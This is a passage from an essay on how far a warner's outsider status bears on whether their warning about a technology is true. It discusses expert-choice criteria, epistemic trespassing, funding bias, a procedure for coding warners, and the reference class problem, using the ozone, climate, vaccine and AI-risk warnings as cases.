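A hit rate calculated from these counts would mean very little for warnings in general, because a case got onto the list only if a critic had already dismissed it. Global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer are both on the list because critics in the 1990s had called them exaggerated. Most of the cases came from four authors or pairs of authors, and 28 of the 88 rows cite the American Council on Science and Health's report. Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the 32 cases they firmly decided (88 per cent) as real risks. If everything they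 did not class as a real risk counted as a false alarm, the rate would be 28 of 88 (32 per cent).

The review also disagrees with Mazur's study where the two overlap. Seven of the 88 rows cite Mazur as calling the alarm false, but Hansen and Tickner classed none of the seven as a false positive and put two of them, mercury in fish and MSG, among the real risks. If both were among Mazur's 13 false alarms, reclassifying them would raise his count of valid warnings to 20 out of 31, or 65 per cent instead of 58. The verdict on mercury is easy to defend, since pregnant women now get official advice about mercury in fish, but the one on MSG is much harder to defend because food safety agencies generally consider it safe at normal levels.

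Above all, Hansen and Tickner counted mistaken regulations, not mistaken warnings. They list Wakefield's claim about vaccines, like the coffee scare, as an unregulated alarm, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain still fell, so anyone counting false warnings would have to include his claim.

Requiring that a government acted also affects who appears among the mistaken. Saccharin, the artificial sweetener, got a warning label in 1977 after Canadian government scientists found that it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that turned out not to apply to people. American agriculture officials expected a maize blight to return as badly as before, but it did not. In 1976 President Ford's advisers, who included the country's leading influenza experts, voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never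 came. A group run by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was among the few objectors, and complained that everyone was being alarmist.

Insiders gave the warnings behind these mistaken regulations. Governments are much more likely to act on a warning from their own scientists than on an outsider's, so an outsider's false alarm rarely leads to a mistaken regulation. A list of mistaken regulations therefore makes outsiders look more reliable than they were.

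## Does any kind of outsider status bear on whether a warning is true?

The hit rate for outsiders across the nine settled warnings ranged from zero to 100 per cent, so we can't yet tell by counting whether to believe an outsider. It may help more to ask how a warner's position could matter. A degree, post, grant or party membership doesn't change the risk itself, so it can bear on the truth of a warning only through what the warner knows, or what they gain or lose by giving it.

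Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares a layperson hearing two experts who disagree to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there, how good each one's eyesight is, and whether either has a reason to lie.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. He thinks the past record may be the best guide. Only someone who knows astronomy can say now whether a solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Past records seldom help with judging warnings, because most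 people who warn give only one warning and the harm may take decades to appear.

Arguments are hard for a layperson to follow, but Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, this is a modest sign that the first has more expertise. The sign can mislead, as it did when Ångström's experiment seemed to refute Arrhenius. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts does not reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. That may be true when both experts are well qualified, but a layperson who only wants to know which warnings deserve investigation needs much less than a justified belief.

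The number of experts on each side is less informative than it looks, because some of them may be repeating others. Goldman demonstrates this with likelihood ratios. If a second person agrees with the first, the ratio for the two together is:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the danger is real ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is not)

If the second person would agree with the first whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1 and it adds no evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent chemist would warn of a real danger 60 per cent of the time and of an imaginary one 20 per cent of the time. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a prior probability of 20 per cent to 43 per cent. A second chemist who independently reached the same view brings the combined ratio to 9 and the probability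 to 69 per cent. The probability stays at 43 per cent if the second chemist took the first one's word.

An outsider can therefore add more support than another insider, because people who trained together are likely to make the same mistakes. Rowland and Molina started from CFCs, and Cicerone and Stolarski from volcanoes and rocket exhaust, so their agreement about chlorine was strong evidence. Evan Hubinger, who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, adds less support to Yudkowsky's warning than Yoshua Bengio, who had rejected such warnings in 2018. Bengio had heard the argument from others, but Goldman counts people as partly independent if they test the reasons against objections before accepting them. An outsider who accepts the insiders' book without testing its argument adds no independent support.

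### Credentials

Universities give degrees to people who have mastered a field's methods, so a warner without one is somewhat less likely to have the necessary skills. This is a good reason for doubt if the listener knows nothing else about the warner. But Goldman points out that the people who award qualifications also expect trainees to accept what they regard as the field's basic facts. A degree is therefore partly a sign of agreement, and lacking one is a weaker reason to doubt a warning that implies one of those facts is wrong. If Callendar had taken a doctorate in meteorology in 1930, his teachers would probably have told him that carbon dioxide hardly mattered.

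A degree also matters less once there is better evidence. Callendar's 1938 paper set out his measurements and calculations, so a meteorologist could check them without knowing his qualifications. A layperson can't check them, but can ask what specialists found wrong with the paper.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This can't be right about everything, since chemists plainly know more than novices about how chlorine reacts. His claim is more plausible for forecasts of how people will use a new technology and how much harm will follow. A lack of credentials should therefore count more against a warner's account of the mechanism than against their forecast.

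### Field

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that experts who pass confident judgement on another field, whom he calls trespassers, are usually unreliable. On his account, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser lacks one or both. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds. Researchers tested this and found no such effect.

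Trespassers often reply that their skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne doubts this in most cases because of experiments on learning. In one, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted better than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But in another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills seem to carry over best between similar tasks. Rowland and Molina had studied compounds like CFCs in the laboratory, so their new task was similar to their earlier work. Geoffrey Hinton is skilled at training neural networks, a task much less similar to predicting what a superhuman system would do.

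Ballantyne's argument also counts against insiders. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Most warnings about technology raise such questions, so nearly everyone who judges one is an outsider to some part of it. The ozone warning needed chemistry, meteorology and, for skin cancer, medicine. Harold Johnston, a chemist, caught the atmospheric scientists' mistake about a reaction rate.

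He recommends that trespassers learn the other field, keep to the narrower questions they can answer, or work with people from the other field, as Rowland and Molina did when they consulted Johnston. Otherwise they should be less confident. He does not object to outsiders investigating a question, so they may still say that something could be dangerous and needs study. His argument counts against the confidence of a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and equally against Yann LeCun's remark about testosterone and the desire to take over the world, which is a claim about biology and psychology.

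Pauling was at least partly an outsider on both fallout and vitamin C, but he was broadly right about fallout. His estimates of its harm relied on geneticists' own figures for the mutations that radiation causes. On vitamin C, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Levy and Varley's rule in *Mind the guardrails* fits this difference. They think relevant skills and evidence can defend a trespasser more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that the trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer.

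The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* criticizes Ballantyne for overlooking the possible benefits of trespassing and for not explaining who decides which group a question belongs to. The carbon dioxide case supports this criticism, since the question belonged to meteorologists for the half-century when most were wrong about it.

### Knowing a field without practising in it

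A person can learn a field without working in it. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins is an example of the second kind. According to a review in *American Scientist*, he spent so long studying physicists who search for gravitational waves that he can pass for an expert in conversation, though he can't do the experiments or the mathematics.

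Notes on the pair's later book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), describe lower levels too. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's papers, but the reader may not know which papers the field takes seriously. Collins and colleagues say gravitational-wave scientists ignored a published paper that challenged their work for reasons that included its style, its unfamiliar journal and its author's few accomplishments. An outsider who has only read the literature would probably miss most of this, as would a machine-learning professor who looks up a few papers on AI safety.

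Some people also have contributory expertise without any certificate. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl landed on hills in Cumbria, north-west England, and government scientists expected contamination in the sheep to fall within weeks. Their forecast suited clay soils, but grass on the hills' acid, peaty soil kept taking up radioactive caesium, and some restrictions on sheep lasted until 2012. The farmers knew the land and how their sheep grazed on it. Collins and Evans re-examine this case and conclude that their theory sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less.

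Interactional expertise is a better guide to whether a warning is true than the warner's discipline is, because a listener can test it by asking specialists who talk to the warner whether they think the warner understands the subject. But it is easy to claim, and *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins's category risks putting activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level.

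### Why a science contest differs from a warning

The best quantitative evidence that distance from a field can help comes from Jeppesen and Lakhani. Twenty-six companies posted 166 problems on the website InnoCentive and offered prizes averaging about $30,000. The companies' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of the problems. More than 12,000 scientists looked at them, 993 sent in solutions, and the companies declared 49 problems solved.

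The finding about distance comes from the 320 people who completed a survey, of whom only 39 had won. They rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise on a scale from 1 (inside) to 7 (outside), with 4 as the boundary. Each additional point was associated with 3.3 per cent higher odds of winning, but this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical respondent was working inside their own field, and about two thirds had doctorates.

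One winner was a protein crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem with the ordinary methods of her field. She was much more like Rowland and Molina than like a self-taught writer with a website. Jeppesen and Lakhani caution against assuming that more distance is always better, because people who felt very far from a problem probably never entered, and the benefit might reverse at greater distances.

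A company can test a solution when it arrives, and the entrant can check it against the company's written criteria before sending it. Wrong answers do little damage because the company can discard them. Going by the study's averages, the companies received about 1,600 submissions, gave prizes to 75 and discarded the rest. People can't discard a false warning so easily, as the fall in British vaccination rates after Wakefield's study showed. The companies also mostly posted problems that their specialists had failed to solve, but an outsider's warning may concern something that specialists have examined and rightly dismissed.

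Part of a warning can resemble a contest problem, though, in that its answer can be checked. Balloon flights in 1975 could test where CFCs broke up, but not how much ozone would disappear or when. A newcomer's different methods are more likely to help with a question that can be tested this way than with a long-range forecast.

### Employment

The access that comes with a job can make a warning much stronger. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had studied the damage to their seals on earlier flights. In 1985 he warned his managers that a seal failure could destroy a shuttle. An outsider could hardly have given such a specific warning. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued that the weather was too cold to launch, but managers overruled them. A seal failed, and seven astronauts died.

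Insiders also have more to lose. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him after he testified about the accident, and he left the company. Until 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Such pressure means fewer warnings reach the public, but it does not make those that do less likely to be true.

Government officials may have the opposite incentive. People are likely to blame a health agency more for an epidemic it failed to foresee than for vaccines that turned out to be unnecessary, so officials may warn on weak evidence. This could explain part of the gap Mazur found between warnings from ordinary research and those from officials and citizen advocates. Outsider status by employment thus has no single effect, because an outsider usually knows less than someone inside the industry but can speak more freely.

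### Funding

Medical researchers have studied the effect of funding more thoroughly than anyone else. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports risk ratios, which show how much more often a given result occurred in the sponsored studies.

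| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. By the usual checks, the sponsored studies were as careful as the others, and better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment), so a reader could not have spotted the bias by looking for sloppy methods. The figure for harms is the closest to a technological warning but also the least certain. It comes from only four papers, and its interval runs from far fewer reassuring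 results in sponsored studies to nearly three times as many.

The difference seems larger where researchers have more freedom in their assumptions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with company sponsors. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, none of the 54 sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, while 13 of the 35 others did. Forecasting the harm from a new technology also requires many assumptions, so the bias in such forecasts may be closer to these figures than to Cochrane's.

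More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the company's treatment in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Companies may choose to fund trials they expect to succeed, so bias may not explain all of this difference. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula, although 32 of the 40 company-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 17 of the other 27.

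The bias can also depend on who will use the result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller benefits in company-funded animal studies than in independent ones, although 18 of the 19 company-funded studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal data. Exxon had reason to want accurate climate forecasts for its own planning, and its private memos were much more accurate than its public statements.

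Funding from those who profit from a technology creates a bias towards reassurance. Outsiders without such funding are free of that bias and will report more of the real dangers, but they can still raise false alarms. Other funders can create a bias towards alarm, as the lawyers who funded Wakefield did. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign, according to Ballantyne. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, put reviews funded by the sweetener industry's competitors in a separate group. Anyone classifying warners should likewise separate those funded by a technology's competitors.

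Goldman also describes a bias that can affect a whole field. Researchers who compete for money may exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and a layperson would find this very hard to detect. This is a reason to listen to critics who don't depend on the field's usual funders, including critics of AI safety research.

### Warnings against the warner's own interest

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them. The same reasoning applies to a company scientist who warns about the company's product. In the invented example below, company scientists warn less often than independent ones, and especially rarely when there is no danger.

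| Invented shares | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientist | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Independent scientist | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |

If the prior probability of danger is 20 per cent, a warning from the company scientist raises it to 71 per cent, and one from the independent scientist raises it to 50. Silence from the company scientist lowers it only to 19 per cent, while silence from the independent scientist lowers it to 11. On these numbers, a listener should give more weight to an insider's warning and to an outsider's silence.

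This depends on the company scientist demanding stronger evidence before speaking. If fear of the employer suppressed true and false warnings equally, the company scientist might warn of 10 per cent of real dangers and 2.5 per cent of imaginary ones, a ratio of 4, the same as for the independent scientist. A demand for stronger evidence seems more realistic than equal suppression, because people seldom risk their jobs over a weak suspicion, but nobody appears to have measured this for technological warnings.

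The ozone and climate cases fit the table fairly well. DuPont's silence in 1974 was weak evidence about whether CFCs were safe, but its decision in 1988 to stop making them was strong evidence that the case against them had become convincing. Exxon's scientists worked for a company that had every reason to hope warming would be small, so their agreement with academic forecasts is stronger evidence than another academic forecast would be.

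A listener also has to know whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest. If the sceptics are right that a particular warning from an AI company is marketing, it serves the company's interest and deserves no extra weight.

### Political stance

A warner's politics mainly affects which dangers the person looks for and how much evidence they want before speaking, not what data or laboratory skills they have. Someone who distrusts large companies may notice pollution that a shareholder overlooks, but may also believe in pollution that isn't there. If distrust increases the rates of true and false warnings in the same proportion, a warning is still equally strong evidence of danger.

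The two protest movements Mazur studied fit this account. Their politics predicted which poison each one feared, but not whether its warning was true. The warning about fallout proved true, and the warning that fluoride causes cancer proved false.

Politics can sometimes affect knowledge. Goldman mentions the argument of feminist philosophers that a research community that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some kinds of evidence or to see their importance. Ralph Nader's group, which objected to the swine flu programme, may be an example of such a viewpoint. Seitz and Singer also distrusted the government's plans, but they were wrong about the climate. Two examples are too few to show whether political outsiders are right more or less often than others.

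There is better evidence that politics affects how people receive a warning. In an experiment published in 2011, the law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials who took different positions on climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed guns. People were much more likely to call a scientist an expert when the scientist's position suited their own political values, even though the credentials were equally good either way.

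## How can warners be classified without knowing who turned out right?

The participants in Kahan's experiment decided who was an expert after reading what each scientist thought. Someone who classifies past warners can make a similar mistake by letting the outcome influence the classification, because nearly everyone who has heard of Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina also knows that they were right. The historical record doesn't help, since opponents call a warner unscientific during the dispute, and later writers count the same person among the leaders of the field if the warning proves true.

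### What opponents call each other during a dispute

Philosophers have never agreed on what separates science from other ways of gaining knowledge, yet journal editors and funding agencies draw the line every day. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists also draw it in public, and place it where it serves them best. In what he called boundary-work, scientists credit science with selected qualities so that a rival activity is excluded. They do this to move into another profession's territory, to protect their work from outside control, or to keep authority to themselves. To exclude rivals within science, they use labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" and "amateur".

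One of his examples is the early nineteenth-century dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs for traits such as benevolence or wit, and that a bump on the skull reveals a large organ. The founder of phrenology, Franz Joseph Gall, was an anatomist and physician, while George Combe, its leading champion in Edinburgh, was a lawyer. The public widely accepted the city's phrenologists as scientists until about 1820.

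The Edinburgh anatomists and their allies said phrenology was too vague to test and that religious ambitions had corrupted it. Combe believed the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton did experiments that seemed to show the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton then challenged him to name a single practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself with Galileo, Harvey and Newton.

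Edinburgh University refused to appoint Combe to its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some of Gall's ideas but did not accept Combe as one of them.

Combe was wrong about skulls, yet he complained of prejudiced experts just as vindicated outsiders do. The anatomists had professional reasons to exclude him, but they were also right that his theory evaded every test, and Gieryn does not accuse them of bad faith. Critics used the same insult for Gall, a trained anatomist, and Combe, a lawyer, so a coder can learn little from it about either man's position.

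Where people draw the line between insiders and outsiders can also depend on whom they are arguing with. John Tyndall, the physicist who measured how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat, told the clergy that science keeps to observable facts, but in arguments with engineers he said that it goes beyond the facts to their unseen causes. He also advised the British government on lighthouses from 1866, but he was the outsider in his dispute with its engineers. The government preferred their advice, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

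Rowland and Molina met similar treatment after 1974. One industrialist called their theory "a science fiction tale", according to the Academy of Achievement, and somebody even suggested that Rowland was a Soviet agent. A coder working from press cuttings might classify him as a political outsider because of that rumour, but an insult is evidence only that somebody wanted the warner to be seen as an outsider. Molina recalled that the small group of specialists received their ideas well, while scientists at large often did not.

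### What writers call the warner afterwards

Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for "their work in atmospheric chemistry", according to the award's official page, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*. Physics Today reported the award under the headline *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995). Such labels were accurate by then, but it is a mistake to apply them to the time of the warning. The Academy of Achievement does this when it calls Rowland "an atmospheric chemist" in its caption to a photograph from January 1975, about six months after the warning.

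Rowland did not describe himself that way. In his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he says he thought about Lovelock's measurements in 1972 "as a chemical kineticist and photochemist", meaning someone who studies how fast reactions happen and how light affects them. In their memoir of him for the National Academy of Sciences, Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022) note that the first hundred or so papers he wrote after moving to Kansas in 1956 all concerned radiation and very energetic atoms.

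Rowland is easy to classify as an insider in hindsight, because atmospheric chemistry now has authority over the ozone layer and he is among its founders. But the field barely existed when he gave his warning. It was only beginning in the early 1970s and did not gain wide recognition until late in the century, so the people who built it came from other disciplines. Rowland's warning attracted some of them. As a graduate student, Ravishankara went to one of his lectures expecting to hear about energetic atoms and came out wanting to study the atmosphere. Rowland later led the founding of a department of earth system science at Irvine.

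False alarms seldom produce a new field, so the people later reclassified as insiders in this way are mostly those who were right. Suppose that, in the invented example of 100 warnings, later writers reclassify only 6 people, all from among the 12 vindicated outsiders. The outsiders' hit rate falls from 17 per cent to 9 per cent (6 of 66), and the insiders' rises from 29 per cent to 41 per cent (14 of 34). The likelihood ratio halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, although nobody's position at the time of the warning has changed.

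Popular accounts often make the opposite error, such as describing Farman's team of government scientists as obscure amateurs. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### A coding procedure

Researchers can determine each warner's position from documents written at the time, and keep that work separate from any judgement about who was right.

1. **Fix the date of the warning.** This is the date of the first documented warning. Later documents count only if they reproduce or cite earlier ones.
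2. **Name the responsible field and institutions from sources of that date.** Useful sources include lists of committee members, grant programmes, journals and textbooks. If they support two fields, the coder fills in two sheets.
3. **Code the five dimensions separately.** Each entry needs its own document. A coder who has found that a warner lacked a post must not infer that the warner also lacked funding.
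4. **Use two coders who do not know the outcome, and report how far they agree.** They work from the same documents and do not discuss the cases until both have finished.
5. **Have somebody else score the truth of the warning, by a separate rule.** The rule should state the exact claim, the evidence that would settle it and the date of the verdict. It should allow "unsettled", and say how to treat a warning that people heeded.
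6. **Publish the hit rate under every definition.** Five dimensions, with "partly outside" counted first as outside and then as inside, give ten rates. Each needs the number of cases beside it.

Hiding the outcome from the coders is the hardest part. An assistant can remove names and later events from the documents and replace "chlorofluorocarbons" with "compound A", but a chemist would still recognise the case. The assistant should therefore ask the coders afterwards which cases they recognised, and check whether they coded those differently. The AI warnings don't need disguising, because nobody knows the outcome yet. If researchers published codings of Yudkowsky, Hinton and the others now, readers could see whether later writers had reclassified those who proved right as insiders.

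The coders' agreement also needs a fair measure, because two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify 20 warners as inside or outside the relevant field. They agree on "outside" for 6 and "inside" for 9 and disagree about the other 5, so they agree on 75 per cent. One coder uses "outside" 9 times and the other 8 times, so chance would give 51 per cent agreement (0.45 × 0.40 for "outside" plus 0.55 × 0.60 for "inside"). Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Each dimension needs its own kappa, since coders will probably agree more often about a warner's degree than about their politics.

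### Rowland, coded as of June 1974

Rowland and Molina wrote in *Nature* on 28 June 1974 that "important consequences may result" from chlorine in the stratosphere. This is mild for a warning, so a strict coder might date the warning from the September press conference instead, but the entries would be the same.

The best clue to the responsible field is the name of the workshops where Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements. The Atomic Energy Commission called them Chemistry-Meteorology Workshops, which suggests that people still saw chemistry and meteorology as separate fields. The sheet below again uses meteorology and atmospheric physics.

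| Dimension | Measured against | Entry | Evidence from 1974 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Scientists with doctorates | Inside | Doctorate in chemistry, Chicago, 1952 |
| Field | Meteorology and atmospheric physics | Outside, or partly outside | Papers mostly on energetic atoms, but two on tritium in the air (1959 and 1961) |
| Employment | Universities and government bodies | Inside | Professor at Irvine since 1964 |
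| Funding | Government agencies | Inside | Atomic Energy Commission contract since 1956, and a 1973 proposal about CFCs |
| Political stance | The US administration and Congress | Unknown | None found |

Two careful coders could disagree about whether Rowland was an outsider by field. He had twice published on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the atmosphere. One coder might count this as atmospheric research and enter "partly outside", while the other might see a radiochemist measuring a radioactive substance that happened to be in the air and enter "outside". The earlier tables used "outside". Changing the entry to "partly outside" would leave Arthur Flemming as the only clear outsider by field among the nine settled warnings, and the hit rate in that column would fall from 50 per cent to zero. The published table should include both results.

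Molina writes that he and Rowland decided to exchange information with "the atmospheric sciences community", as if they did not yet belong to it. This supports classifying them as outsiders, but he wrote it after they won the Nobel Prize. The coder should use such recollections only to find documents of the time, such as Rowland's 1973 proposal, because later accounts differ. For example, Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues date Rowland's train journey to 1971, not 1970, and describe his companion as a meteorologist, not a commission official.

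A different person then scores whether the warning was true. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but natural swings in ozone still hid any loss over the middle latitudes, so a scorer working in 1980 should have entered "unsettled". Once expeditions had traced the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, the entry should have changed to "true". The forecast was a loss of 5 to 15 per cent over the middle latitudes by 2050 if emissions grew to many times their 1970s level. Governments prevented that growth, so nobody will observe the result. The scorer therefore has to judge whether the harm would have followed if people had ignored the warning.

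### The reference class problem

Even perfect coding would not show which of the ten hit rates applies to a new warner. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated this problem with a hypothetical John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. In the example, nine in ten English people suffer from a stay in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from one. Both figures can be correct, but they lead to opposite advice for Smith.

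The philosopher Alan Hájek set out the general problem in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). Any event belongs to many classes, each class can have a different frequency, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. Hájek argued that this problem, usually treated as a difficulty for those who define probability as frequency, also affects other theories of probability, unless they have so little content that they can't guide anyone's beliefs.

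Hájek split the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is. He thought this question goes away once we treat probability as always relative to a condition. The probability that a warning is true given that the warner is an outsider by field is then a different quantity from the probability given that the warner is an outsider by employment, and the two no more conflict than the distances from London to Paris and from London to Rome. The second question is which of these probabilities should guide someone deciding what to believe. Hájek conceded that this question remains, and it is the one that matters to someone listening to a warning.

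### Choosing the narrowest class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An Englishman with tuberculosis, for example, would use figures on English people with the disease. The method works for insurers, who have millions of records, but there are too few warnings to use it here. If each of the five dimensions could only be "inside" or "outside", there would be 32 combinations, so 30 warnings would average less than one per combination. Adding "partly outside" as a third option would raise the number of combinations to 243. The only person who matched Yudkowsky on four of the five dimensions was Guy Callendar, who did not give a warning.

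Narrowing a class also makes its hit rate less certain. If 18 of 30 outsiders' warnings were true, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 42 to 75 per cent. If a narrower class contained 6 of those warnings and 4 were true, it would run from about 30 to 90 per cent. With a few dozen cases, the narrowest usable class consists of people who are outsiders on one dimension, and someone still has to choose that dimension.

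### Weighting cases by similarity

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose to keep every past case but give more weight to those that resemble the new one:

probability that the new warning is true = total weight of the true past warnings ÷ total weight of all past warnings

One simple trial is to weight each of the nine settled warnings by the share of four dimensions (all except politics) on which its entry matches Yudkowsky's. The warnings from Flemming, Carson and Exxon's scientists then get 0.5 each, Rowland and Molina's joint warning and Wertheimer's get 0.25 each, and the others get zero. The true warnings account for 1.25 of the total weight of 2, or 63 per cent. Matching against Hinton's entry instead gives 81 per cent.

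These figures look more stable than the earlier ones, which ran from zero to 100 per cent, but the equal weights are arbitrary. Yudkowsky's figure would return to zero if only credentials counted, and to 100 per cent if only employment did. Gilboa and colleagues would estimate the weights by finding which kinds of similarity best predicted past outcomes. Nine warnings, only two of them false, are too few for that. A few dozen might show that one dimension matters a great deal, but could hardly separate the effects of five.

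More data would help, but warnings about technology come one at a time and in small numbers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when a system makes predictions about many individuals at once, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem efficiently, although they can't solve it for a single individual.

### Averaging over classes

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the danger from AI combine many reference classes, so that the choice of any one class doesn't decide the result. He gives less weight to classes he finds less informative and replaces any frequency of zero or one with the next most extreme figure.

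Averaging still requires choosing a type of average. Freitas-Groff reports two averages, calculated from the same figures, for the share of species that die out after a more intelligent one arrives. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 per cent, about thirteen times the weighted geometric mean of 0.524 per cent. The arithmetic mean adds the frequencies and divides, so a few high values pull it up, whereas the geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root.

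The plain average of outsiders' four hit rates among the settled warnings is 54 per cent. But Carson and Exxon's scientists are outsiders by both employment and funding, so the average counts them twice. This overlap would remain with a few dozen cases, and an average would seem to rest on four independent pieces of evidence when it was closer to one or two.

### Setting the class aside

Some people would rather judge the argument than ask how often similar people were right. The dispute is usually about the "outside view", which means forecasting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. The term does not refer to the views of outsiders.

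In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that people who think about AI should stop using the phrase "outside view". He had once recommended taking the outside view himself, but then noticed that people used the phrase for at least eight different things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd and distrusting an idea because it sounds weird. One model of when advanced AI would arrive was on both his list of "outside views" and his list of "inside views". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. He thought the other methods were benefiting from the good reputation of reference classes without having earned it.

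Kokotajlo said he loved reference classes and wanted people to keep using them. But he also wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call a comparison an analogy if it rests on few cases or loose similarities. By that standard, most arguments about outsiders are analogies. Rodney Brooks, for example, counted no cases when he said that the people alarmed about AI didn't work in the field. He was asking his audience to defer to those who did.

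Some readers defended the phrase. One wrote that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that listeners can just ask what a speaker means. Another found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns, which most "outside" methods use, from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice but said that a poll would be the best way to learn whether it had helped.

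Forecasters have a better defence of the reference classes themselves. Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that statistics of similar cases (the "outside view") are much more likely to give a realistic estimate than a detailed forecast made with equal skill. He also cites *Superforecasting*, in which Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that people use the outside view to end a conversation, and others complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that a class should begin the conversation, and that comparing several at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

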